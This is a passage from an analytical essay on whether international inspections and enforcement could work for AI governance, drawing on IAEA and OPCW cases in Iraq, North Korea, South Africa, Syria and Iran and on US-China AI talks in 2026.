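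After a summit in Washington later that month, both governments confirmed that they would create a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to continue the dialogue, with another meeting due by November. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

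Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address its security risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on minimum guardrails, but says that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just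 before the meeting.

These contacts weaken the claim that the two rivals cannot cooperate on AI at all. But they have not produced inspections or a way to verify the military promise, and the United States still opposes global rules. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the contacts are shallow, because agreeing to answer a telephone requires little of a government. Shallow agreements can still lead to deeper ones. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed to their first limits on missile numbers nine years later, but there may not be that much time to reach similar agreements on AI.

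### What would change sceptics' minds

Someone persuaded by Downs and colleagues would want evidence that a government or company had given up something valuable after a critical review, even though it faced no penalty for refusing. A good example would be a developer delaying a profitable model because of an international report while its competitors went ahead. Statistical comparisons of similar countries with and without review could also help.

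People worried about great-power control would have reason to worry less if a monitoring body could find against the United States or China and get that government to change course, or if both countries accepted the same inspections. A treaty signed by 150 countries that have no frontier AI developers should do little to reassure them.

A practical trial could test the objection that AI is poorly suited to international monitoring. One government could hide a large training run among its ordinary computing work, and inspectors from another could try to find it. If they succeeded repeatedly, even as training methods changed, the objection would be much weaker. The case for preferring national law would also be weaker if a model that one country had banned caused serious harm there after its release abroad. Neither result would settle the matter for someone who objects to international control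 on principle, as the US government partly does.

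## Can inspectors find what a state hides?

Nobody has yet tried to hide a large AI training run from foreign inspectors, but several governments have hidden nuclear work from the IAEA. There is a fair amount of evidence about what its inspectors noticed, what they missed and who told them where to look.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors went twice a year to Tuwaitha, a research centre south of Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. Just before the 1991 Gulf War, the agency described Iraq's record as "exemplary" (Hymans 2014). By then Iraq had spent about a decade on a secret programme that ran from extracting uranium to designing the bomb. Two former inspectors cited in *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Milhollin 1993) thought that Iraq was 18 to 30 months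 from its first critical mass of weapon material when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

Every part of this programme began at Tuwaitha, the one site the inspectors knew well. Tuwaitha had hundreds of buildings, but the safeguards agreement gave inspectors access to only four locations: two research reactors, a fuel store and a small laboratory that made fuel. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), these took up little more than a quarter of the site. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq built an earth bank about 30 metres high, which hid the rest of the site from anyone outside. Former inspectors interviewed in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, from the American national laboratory PNNL, say that Iraq could use even the declared buildings for other work between the visits in April and November.

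Baute (2004), who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* that governments at the time expected any country that had signed the NPT to keep its word, so the agency only had to check what the country declared. The rules did not require anyone to ask what a country had left out. Inspectors could therefore do their work properly and still miss a bomb programme.

Better use of public information would have uncovered some of Iraq's secret uranium enrichment. By the late 1980s, open sources and intelligence files contained evidence that Iraq had bought equipment abroad for its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. But Iraq was also enriching uranium with huge magnets, a method the United States had used during the Second World War. Iraq made almost all of the equipment for this method itself, and hardly anyone outside the programme knew about it.

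Declared material was also at risk. After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash plan to take highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb with it, as exportcontrols.info describes. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit, but they came only about every six months, and the IAEA estimates that irradiated fuel can be turned into weapon parts in one to three months. The agency learned of the plan only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had supervised the weapons programmes, left the country in August 1995.

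### Unlimited access and the Additional Protocol

After the war the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq at any time, read any document and interview anyone. Iraq's first declaration was a single page denying that it had a nuclear programme. The inspectors visited and photographed Tarmiya, an industrial site with a suspiciously large electricity supply. In Vienna, a Manhattan Project veteran recognised from the photographs a two-stage plant for enriching uranium with magnets. The next team photographed one of the magnets on a lorry while Iraqi soldiers shot at them. By the third inspection, in July 1991, Iraq had admitted that Tarmiya was for enriching uranium.

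A tip led inspectors to documents proving that Iraq had been designing a weapon. Iraqi officials kept moving sensitive papers to stay ahead of the inspectors, but a source inside the country told the team where some were in time to find them. When the inspectors refused to leave without the documents, the Iraqis trapped them in a car park.

Inspectors still needed years to understand the whole programme. Iraq denied the purpose of its weapons-design centre at Al Atheer until 1995, although inspectors had destroyed it in 1992. Iraq also sent spokesmen to interviews instead of the engineers who had done the work. One former inspector told PNNL that the team needed about four years to understand the centrifuge programme, and could have done it in four months if it had met the right people at the start.

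The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA developed in response to Iraq, gives inspectors some of these powers. A government must describe every building on a declared nuclear site and report its nuclear research, including research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may ask to see any of those buildings, in some cases at two hours' notice if they are already on the site. Baute thinks that with these powers the IAEA would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha.

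That is plausible for Tuwaitha, but Tarmiya is a harder case because it was not a declared site and contained equipment that Iraq had built without much foreign help. The protocol lets inspectors request visits to places like this, but they first need a reason to choose one factory among thousands. Baute also complained to PNNL that newspapers describe the protocol as access "anytime, anywhere", which the IAEA had in Iraq only because Iraq had lost a war.

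### North Korea's plutonium

Until 1992, the IAEA had checked little in North Korea beyond a research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union. A comprehensive safeguards agreement came into force that year, allowing inspectors to begin checking the rest of the country's nuclear work. North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel once, in 1990, and had obtained less than 100 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the building where this had happened and took samples of the plutonium and the waste.

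Plutonium from a reactor includes a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. The chemical process that separates plutonium also removes the americium, so the amount of americium found later shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. After one year about 4.7% of the plutonium-241 has decayed, and after three years about 13.5%. The laboratories found plutonium of several different ages, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste and the product also contained different mixtures of plutonium isotopes, and Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared them to two gloves that "don't fit". The mixtures should have matched if the waste and the product came from the same batch.

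The declaration was therefore false, and inspectors had shown this within months of their first visits under the new agreement. But they could not work out from the samples how much plutonium North Korea had made. It might have been a few more grams or enough for a bomb or two. To find out, they needed to examine the waste. Satellite pictures from American intelligence showed what looked like a waste store that North Korea had covered with earth and planted with trees. The inspectors recognised the design because they had seen a similar one in Iraq. After looking at the pictures, the IAEA's Board backed a special inspection, which North Korea refused.

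This is probably the best detective work in the agency's history, but it involved some luck. North Korea was not yet obliged to allow the wipe samples, and agreed because its officials didn't realise how much a laboratory could learn from them, which every government now knows. The evidence also came from a declared building, while only another government's satellites revealed the suspected waste store.

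### South Africa's dismantled bombs

Inspectors had the most help in South Africa. According to SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, the government had secretly dismantled seven nuclear devices by 1991. South Africa joined the NPT that year, and inspectors began checking its stock of highly enriched uranium. President F. W. de Klerk did not announce that the country had built nuclear weapons until March 1993. South Africa had included the uranium from the bombs in its declared inventory all along, without saying where it came from.

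The inspectors then had to decide whether South Africa had kept any back. They went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant and calculated how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced, given what went in and what came out as waste. The figures did not balance at first, but after more work the IAEA concluded that they were consistent with the declared stock, within the uncertainty of the measurements. Inspectors also checked the records of the dismantling and watched South Africans make the test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable.

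A government that wants to show it has disarmed can largely prove it, even if it dismantled its weapons in secret. South Africa's case was easier to verify than most because the government opened its records, made its engineers available, and had nothing to gain from keeping any bombs.

### Syria's reactor

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Syria had cleared and levelled the site by the end of October. The IAEA was not told until April 2008 that the building had been a reactor, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010).

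Syria allowed one visit to the site, in June 2008, and insisted that the building had been a military one connected with missiles. The inspectors had no building to examine and little cooperation afterwards, so they worked from what remained. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) sets out their reasoning:

- The building had about the same dimensions as North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, and pictures from two governments, taken just after the bombing, showed what looked like heavy shielding and a pond for used fuel.
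- The pumps on the river could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor. Syria claimed that they supplied a water treatment plant, but it had connected them to the plant only after the bombing.
- Samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria blamed the Israeli missiles, which the IAEA thought unlikely because of the particles' shape and where they lay.

The IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its Board found Syria in non-compliance in June 2011. The agency could not draw conclusions about three other locations that might have been connected with the reactor, because Syria would not let inspectors see them.

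Little more came out until the end of Bashar al-Assad's rule. In 2024 his government let inspectors take samples at those three locations. The samples contained processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Assad fell that December. The new government granted unrestricted access in June 2025, and on 17 July 2026 it wrote to the IAEA about another site, outside Damascus. Grossi said inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach what was there (Liechtenstein, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

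Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Syria had made the fuel itself. Excavation at the bombed site had uncovered a cooling system consistent with a reactor (Associated Press, 2026, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*). On 9 September the IAEA Board agreed by consensus to end the finding of non-compliance (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*).

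The inspectors were right in 2011, from rather thin evidence, but they were much less successful at finding the uranium. While the IAEA had a formal investigation open, Syria was storing more than 70 tonnes of natural uranium at a place the inspectors had never heard of. The agency's significant quantity for natural uranium is 10 tonnes. The inspectors did better at a small research reactor that Syria had declared and that they visited routinely. They noticed a few unexpected particles there in 2008 and 2009, and kept asking until Syria admitted to preparing tens of grams of a uranium compound at the site.

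Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States had been watching "Site 99" for two years, and that Israeli officials said Assad had stored material from the reactor project there. The inspectors' visits came after American diplomacy with both Syria and Israel. A revolution and a cooperative new government did more to settle the case than any of the IAEA's powers.

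In *Syria*, the British statement to the Board, Farrey (2026) looks forward to hearing where the material came from and urges Syria to bring an Additional Protocol into force, which Syria still has not done. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two other locations in August but were still waiting for the results from their samples.

### Detecting nuclear tests

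The organisation that monitors nuclear tests avoids the problem of access by detecting them from a distance. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have either not ratified it or withdrawn their ratification. Its monitoring organisation in Vienna operates anyway, using more than 300 stations around the world that record ground tremors, sound in the sea and air, and traces of radioactivity.

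The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first had a yield of less than a kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's, yet about two weeks later a station in northern Canada, more than 7,000 km away, picked up radioactive xenon consistent with it. The stations also recorded the tremor from the 2009 test but found no radioactive gas. The right to send inspectors to the site will exist only when the treaty is in force.

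North Korea never signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it could not prevent seismometers in other countries from detecting its nuclear tests, because the explosions shook the rock there. Most weapons work produces no such signal. South Africa built its bombs without ever announcing a test, and seismometers could not have detected the magnets Iraq used to enrich uranium at Tarmiya. A government might also muffle a very small explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

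### Chemical stockpiles and challenge inspections

The OPCW has the most complete record of verifying declared weapons. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. OPCW inspectors checked the stocks and stayed at the destruction plants during operation to make sure that the material going in matched what the country had declared. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023.

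This is a big achievement, but it depended on the owners deciding to give the weapons up, and it covers only the weapons they declared. Syria had kept some back, and its new government is now working with the OPCW to dispose of chemical weapons from the Assad years (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*).

The treaty lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory where it suspects hidden weapons. The accused country has no right to refuse, and *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that the OPCW can begin an inspection at 12 hours' notice. On paper this is the strongest inspection power in any global arms treaty, but no government has ever used it.

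A government that asks for a challenge inspection has to explain its suspicions, which may expose its sources. If the inspectors find nothing, it looks foolish, and the other side may demand an inspection in return. The inspection may also fail, because the country can keep the team out of the site for up to 108 hours after it arrives, long enough to move a good deal of material, and may cover equipment it says is unrelated. The power to request an inspection may deter some cheating, but nobody has used it in almost 30 years, so a cheat could reasonably guess that nobody will. The IAEA was similarly cautious in Syria, where it never invoked its right to a special inspection.

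### Depending on other governments' intelligence

Inspectors have done well with declared sites and material, but poorly at finding undeclared ones without help. That help came from satellites in North Korea, a human source in Iraq, and opponents of the government in Iran. The true rate of detection could be lower than these cases suggest, because a country that hid its work successfully would not appear in the record.

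Inspecting declared sites still makes cheating harder. Nobody has caught a government building a bomb from safeguarded material while inspections continued, although Iraq planned to. A government that cannot use its declared plants to make a bomb has to build secret ones, which costs more and involves more people who might talk. But inspectors then depend on somebody passing on what those people say.

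Governments with good intelligence may keep it to themselves. Israel bombed the reactor in Syria instead of telling the IAEA about it, and publicly acknowledged the strike only in March 2018, as the IAEA (2025) records. Israel probably feared that an inspection would give Syria time to finish the reactor or hide the equipment. But by the time the agency heard about the reactor, the best evidence was gone. In its 2011 report the IAEA regretted both the delay and the use of force before it could establish the facts.

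Intelligence can also be wrong. Inspectors were out of Iraq from the end of 1998 until November 2002, and Baute describes how governments relied in the meantime on defectors' stories that nobody could check and on the worst interpretation of unclear evidence. When the inspectors returned, they made 247 inspections at 147 sites and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. They also established that documents supposedly showing Iraq buying uranium from Niger, which the United States had given them, were forged. The inspectors' findings on the nuclear programme contradicted the American government's claims and turned out to be right. This suggests that inspectors are better at testing accusations than at discovering what to accuse a country of.

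Selective sharing of intelligence is harder to correct than forgery. A government is more likely to report its enemies than its friends, and is unlikely to report itself, so an agency that relies on a few countries' satellites will tend to investigate those countries' opponents. The accused country can then say the evidence was fabricated, and the agency may be unable to publish enough to prove otherwise. Suspicion grows if governments also get intelligence from the inspectors, as the United States did when it spied through UN inspectors in Iraq. For AI, the United States and China would each have good reason to report the other, so their reports might cover the two most important countries fairly well. Other countries would have to trust those reports or find another source.

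The IAEA has also bought commercial satellite images since they became available at the end of 1999, though Baute warns that they are far from enough to establish whether nuclear work is going on. In Iraq, inspectors also used sales records. They noted the model and serial number of each relevant machine, then asked the manufacturer, through its government, what else it had sold there. If the company had supplied five machines and the inspectors had seen one, they asked Iraq for the other four. Baute told PNNL that this worked extremely well for imported equipment. It would not have worked for the magnets, because Iraq made them itself.

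## What happens after a violation is found

After inspectors find a violation, other governments decide how to respond. The IAEA or the OPCW has made formal findings against Iran, North Korea and Syria. The consequences ranged from a detailed agreement to almost nothing, and one finding came a day before a bombing campaign.

### Iran's referral and the 2015 agreement

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, and IAEA inspectors soon learned that Iran had hidden parts of its nuclear work for about 18 years. The agency had reported the main breaches by November 2003, but its Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005 and did not refer Iran to the Security Council until February 2006.

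The delay was mostly deliberate. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had agreed to suspend uranium enrichment and apply the Additional Protocol while they talked. Their main threat was a referral. That threat had stopped working by August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium, and the Board then made its finding. Iran responded to the referral by dropping the protocol, so inspectors lost the wider access it had given them.

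The Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006 and tightened them three times by 2010. Wasil credits the sanctions with setting off the negotiations that led to the 2015 agreement. They probably helped, especially after the United States and the EU added much harsher measures against Iran's oil and banks in 2012. But Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 during the same period, and the talks made much more progress once the United States accepted that Iran could keep some enrichment. The referral gave governments grounds for sanctions, and the sanctions gave Iran a reason to bargain, but this took nine years and the programme grew for most of that time.

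The 2015 agreement set limits that inspectors could measure. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it. The 300 kg was the weight of a uranium-fluorine compound, which would contain about 203 kg of uranium. At 3.67% enrichment, 7.4 kg of that would be uranium-235, a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. For the first ten years, Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges. The US government estimated that under these limits Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

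Inspectors also got more access than they have in most countries. Iran applied the Additional Protocol again and let the IAEA follow its uranium from the mine onwards and monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. A secret enrichment plant would then have needed its own secret supply of uranium and centrifuge parts. If Iran objected to a visit to a suspicious site, a dispute procedure limited the delay to 24 days.

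The agreement with Iran also included a way around the Security Council veto. The Council lifted its sanctions, but if a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that vote. Russia and China therefore gave up their usual power to protect Iran with a veto.

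### From the American withdrawal to the strikes of June 2025

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits, but the United States withdrew from the agreement in May 2018. According to Wasil, the Trump administration argued that it gave Iran too much for too little and lacked adequate inspection. Favourable reports had not protected Iran from American sanctions, so it had less reason to keep complying. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then exceeded them step by step. In February 2021 it ended the additional inspections, and two months later it began enriching uranium to 60%.

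On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance again, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. The finding mainly concerned Iran's failure to explain traces of uranium at old sites it had never declared. The same day, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined nine days later.

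The finding probably did not cause the strikes, since Israel must have prepared an operation of that size long before the vote. Nor did it authorise anyone to use force, and the Board had not referred it to the Security Council. The finding may have slightly affected the timing of the strikes, and it gave Israel something to cite in its defence. Diplomacy may have affected the timing as much, since American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman on 15 June.

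The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. They also left inspectors not knowing where the enriched uranium was. That September, Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 procedure to restore the UN sanctions over Russian and Chinese objections. The procedure worked as its designers intended, but the sanctions did not get inspectors back into the bombed sites.

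### The war of 2026 and the closed sites

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the American and Iranian governments agreed on a memorandum to end the war. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), the memorandum called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and for the United States to waive its sanctions without permanently ending them.

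The two governments soon gave different accounts of what this meant for inspections. The Straits Times' *Vance hails ‘good foundation’ for Iran deal after direct talks* (2026) reports that the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, said Iran had agreed to let inspectors return. As the same round of talks ended, Iran said inspectors could not visit the main bombed sites, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). More fighting followed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reports that the two sides were negotiating quietly again by early November.

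The IAEA reported that month that the only place its inspectors had visited since June 2025 was the undamaged Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%. They had still not verified the stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%. The agency also did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

Iran argues that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president keeps threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. Associated Press reports that Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that what it tells the IAEA must stay confidential. *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, reports Iran's view that normal safeguards are "materially impracticable" under attack. At the Board's November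 meeting, the Iranian ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

At the same meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Their joint statement cited Grossi's view that there was "no current technical reason" to keep inspectors out (quoted in Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA has said it could resume work at short notice and has suggested that Iran start with gradual measures.

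The Western reply shows that inspectors could do the work, but it does not really answer Iran's objection. An honest declaration would reveal where any surviving uranium is, and one of the four governments asking for the declaration has repeatedly bombed Iran. But if the threat of attack excused a government from inspection, almost any country with a suspicious programme could use the excuse, since most have enemies. Iran had also left questions about its old sites unanswered for years before the strikes. Secrecy may also make another attack more likely, because governments that can't rule out a hidden bomb programme have more reason to strike.

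### North Korea's two referrals

In March 1993, a month after refusing the special inspection, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, and the Council merely called on North Korea to reconsider.

The finding still led the United States to open direct talks, and in June North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. A year later, North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors take the measurements that could have shown how much plutonium it had made earlier. The United States considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and the two governments reached an agreement in October 1994.

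Under this Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and the promise of two modern power reactors. Inspectors stayed at the site for eight years and confirmed the freeze. But the agreement let North Korea put off a full account of its past plutonium production until the new reactors were well advanced. They never got that far, so the question behind the original finding went unanswered.

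North Korea was also cheating. In October 2002 American officials accused it of secretly working to enrich uranium, which inspectors watching the plutonium site could not have seen. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it announced it was leaving the treaty. It claimed it had to give only one day of the required three months' notice, because it had used up the rest in 1993.

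The Board made a second referral that February, but the Security Council took no action on it for more than three years. During that time, North Korea separated plutonium from fuel it had previously left unprocessed. It tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later. Sanctions might also have failed in 2003, but by 2006 the Council had to persuade North Korea to give up a weapon it already had.

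### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria gave up most of its chemical weapons before any international body had formally blamed it for using them. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Under Russian and American pressure, and to avert the strikes, Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty on 14 September (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). Two days later, UN investigators confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not let them say who had used it.

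Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed in 2014 and destroyed. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production plants Syria had declared. But its inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), they have raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved only seven. The others involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

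The attacks also continued. According to L'Orient Today, UN and OPCW investigators repeatedly concluded that government forces had used sarin and chlorine in attacks that killed or injured thousands. Syria and Russia denied it, and Russia used its veto to protect Syria from UN sanctions and to close one of the investigations. The United States sometimes acted without waiting for a finding. In April 2017 it fired missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, about six months before investigators attributed the attack to the Syrian government.

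In 2020 a new OPCW team found that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks, declare all its remaining chemical weapons, and resolve the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the member states took away its right to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold any office in the organisation, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. No member had received this penalty before. There is little sign that it influenced Assad, who still had not met any of the three demands when he fell in December 2024.

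The new government has been far more helpful. By May 2026 OPCW teams had visited more than 20 places, interviewed former weapons experts and received dozens of boxes of documents. They had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria had originally declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved. The government does not yet fully control the evidence. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from one site, and the army opened an investigation.

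The OPCW had said that Syria would get its rights back only after completing all three measures. In November 2025 its members adopted *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Council restore them in view of "any progress made". The Council did so on 9 July 2026, although the OPCW had reported in May that Syria had completed none of the measures. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* counts 67 sponsors of the decision, which passed by consensus. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the decision a reward for "constructive engagement".

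This was a reasonable way to treat a government that had not committed the original violations and was helping to uncover them. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. But relaxing the conditions could lead another government to expect the same before it has finished the work. The OPCW's members seem to have worried about this, because they specified that their decision sets no precedent.

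### What deals, sanctions and force achieved

Each country gave up the most when it had something definite to gain. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges. North Korea kept its plutonium work frozen for eight years while receiving oil and expecting reactors, and Syria handed over its declared chemicals to avoid air strikes. Sanctions without a workable deal did much less. Iran expanded its programme before the 2015 agreement and again after the American withdrawal, and North Korea tested five more bombs after the sanctions of 2006.

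The comparison probably makes the deals look more effective than they were, because governments already willing to accept limits are more likely to sign a deal. Downs and colleagues describe a similar selection effect for treaties in general. Iran was also losing oil revenue when it negotiated, and Syria faced an imminent attack, so these cases are better evidence for combining pressure with a way out than for rewards alone.

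The deals left a lot unresolved. Syria kept some of its chemical weapons, and North Korea started a second route to the bomb. The IAEA's Board closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work in December 2015, but the undeclared sites behind the 2025 finding came to light afterwards. Governments that have spent years negotiating a deal have a reason not to insist on answers that might wreck it, so inspectors may get less support for awkward questions once the deal is in force.

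The deals with Iran and North Korea also broke down under American presidents who had not negotiated them and disliked them. Wasil's lesson for AI is that a major power can leave an agreement if its leaders change their minds. A country that expects this will value promised sanctions relief less and may keep the means to restart its programme. Iran had kept enough centrifuges and expertise to exceed its old level within a few years.

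Using force destroyed equipment but produced little information. The strikes on Iran left inspectors knowing less than before, and the American missiles fired at Syria in 2017 did not make its declaration more honest. The threat of force in 2013 achieved more, because Syria could avoid an attack by doing something specific that inspectors could check. Such threats would be much less credible against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons.

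### Whether monitoring bodies need their own enforcement power

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires information about what someone has done, a body that can demand an explanation, and the ability of that body to impose consequences. The IAEA and the OPCW are fairly well equipped to gather information and demand explanations, but they depend on governments to impose most consequences.

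The Security Council failed to punish North Korea after two referrals, and Russia shielded Syria. Wasil also notes that the OPCW opened no official investigation after the United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. A monitoring body that could impose penalties without asking the Council might have done better in at least some of these cases.

But the penalties that a monitoring body could realistically impose are weak. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights on its own authority, and Assad ignored it. Losing IAEA technical help would hardly have stopped North Korea, which left the agency in 1994. Restrictions on oil sales and banks did hurt Iran, but they worked because the United States and the EU control access to large markets. A legal right to order an oil embargo would not have helped the IAEA much if those governments had refused to apply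 it.

The automatic return of sanctions on Iran suggests a better option: governments could agree on the penalty in advance and let no single government block it. The monitoring body would then only need to report the facts. An AI agreement could use the same rule, for example by suspending chip exports to a country after an adverse finding unless a vote stopped it. The United States and China would have to accept the rule before either was accused. Russia and China accepted such a rule in advance for Iran, but it might be harder for governments to accept one that could penalize them. The rule would also guarantee only the penalty, not compliance. Iran has kept its sites closed for more than a year since the sanctions returned.

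### Whether that power would cost them access

The opposite worry is that governments would shut out inspectors who could punish them. The IAEA has lost access because of its findings. Iran dropped the Additional Protocol after the 2006 referral and suspended cooperation after the 2025 strikes, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT after the IAEA demanded a special inspection. The agency could not impose sanctions or use force in any of these cases, but governments held it responsible for what others did, or might do, with its reports. Keeping inspectors separate from enforcement therefore protects their access less than one might hope.

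Enforcement can also win access. Iraq had to accept inspections without limits after losing a war, Syria accepted the OPCW under threat of attack, and Iran agreed to its most intrusive inspections in return for sanctions relief. Countries that may lose business because of an FATF report still let its assessors visit, since they would probably lose more by refusing to cooperate. Whether enforcement wins access seems to depend largely on whether a government can end the penalty by cooperating. Iran now argues that it cannot, because letting inspectors in would not stop the threats and might help an attacker.

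These were mostly weak or isolated countries, so their cases are little evidence of whether powerful ones would join a body that could punish them. The United States and China have not accepted comprehensive inspections even from the IAEA, and they would probably be at least as reluctant to let a body that could impose real penalties inspect their data centres.

Member governments would also want to know who could read the inspectors' reports. A detailed account of a data centre's layout and security could help a rival steal a model or sabotage the site, whether or not the inspectors found a violation. An AI agency would therefore have to keep such details from other members, including those that enforced its findings. It could give them a conclusion and enough evidence to justify it, but governments asked to impose costly penalties may want to see the details first.

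## Does reporting change behaviour when nobody is punished?

Most bodies that collect reports from governments cannot impose penalties or refer a bad report to anyone else. A new AI body would probably start in the same position, so it matters whether reporting achieves anything by itself. Researchers have studied this for decades and still disagree.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 synthesis by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only about 82 had enough detail to combine statistically, and the team analysed 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with Poirier.

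The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). If a treaty had no effect, chance alone would rarely produce a value above 2 or below −2.

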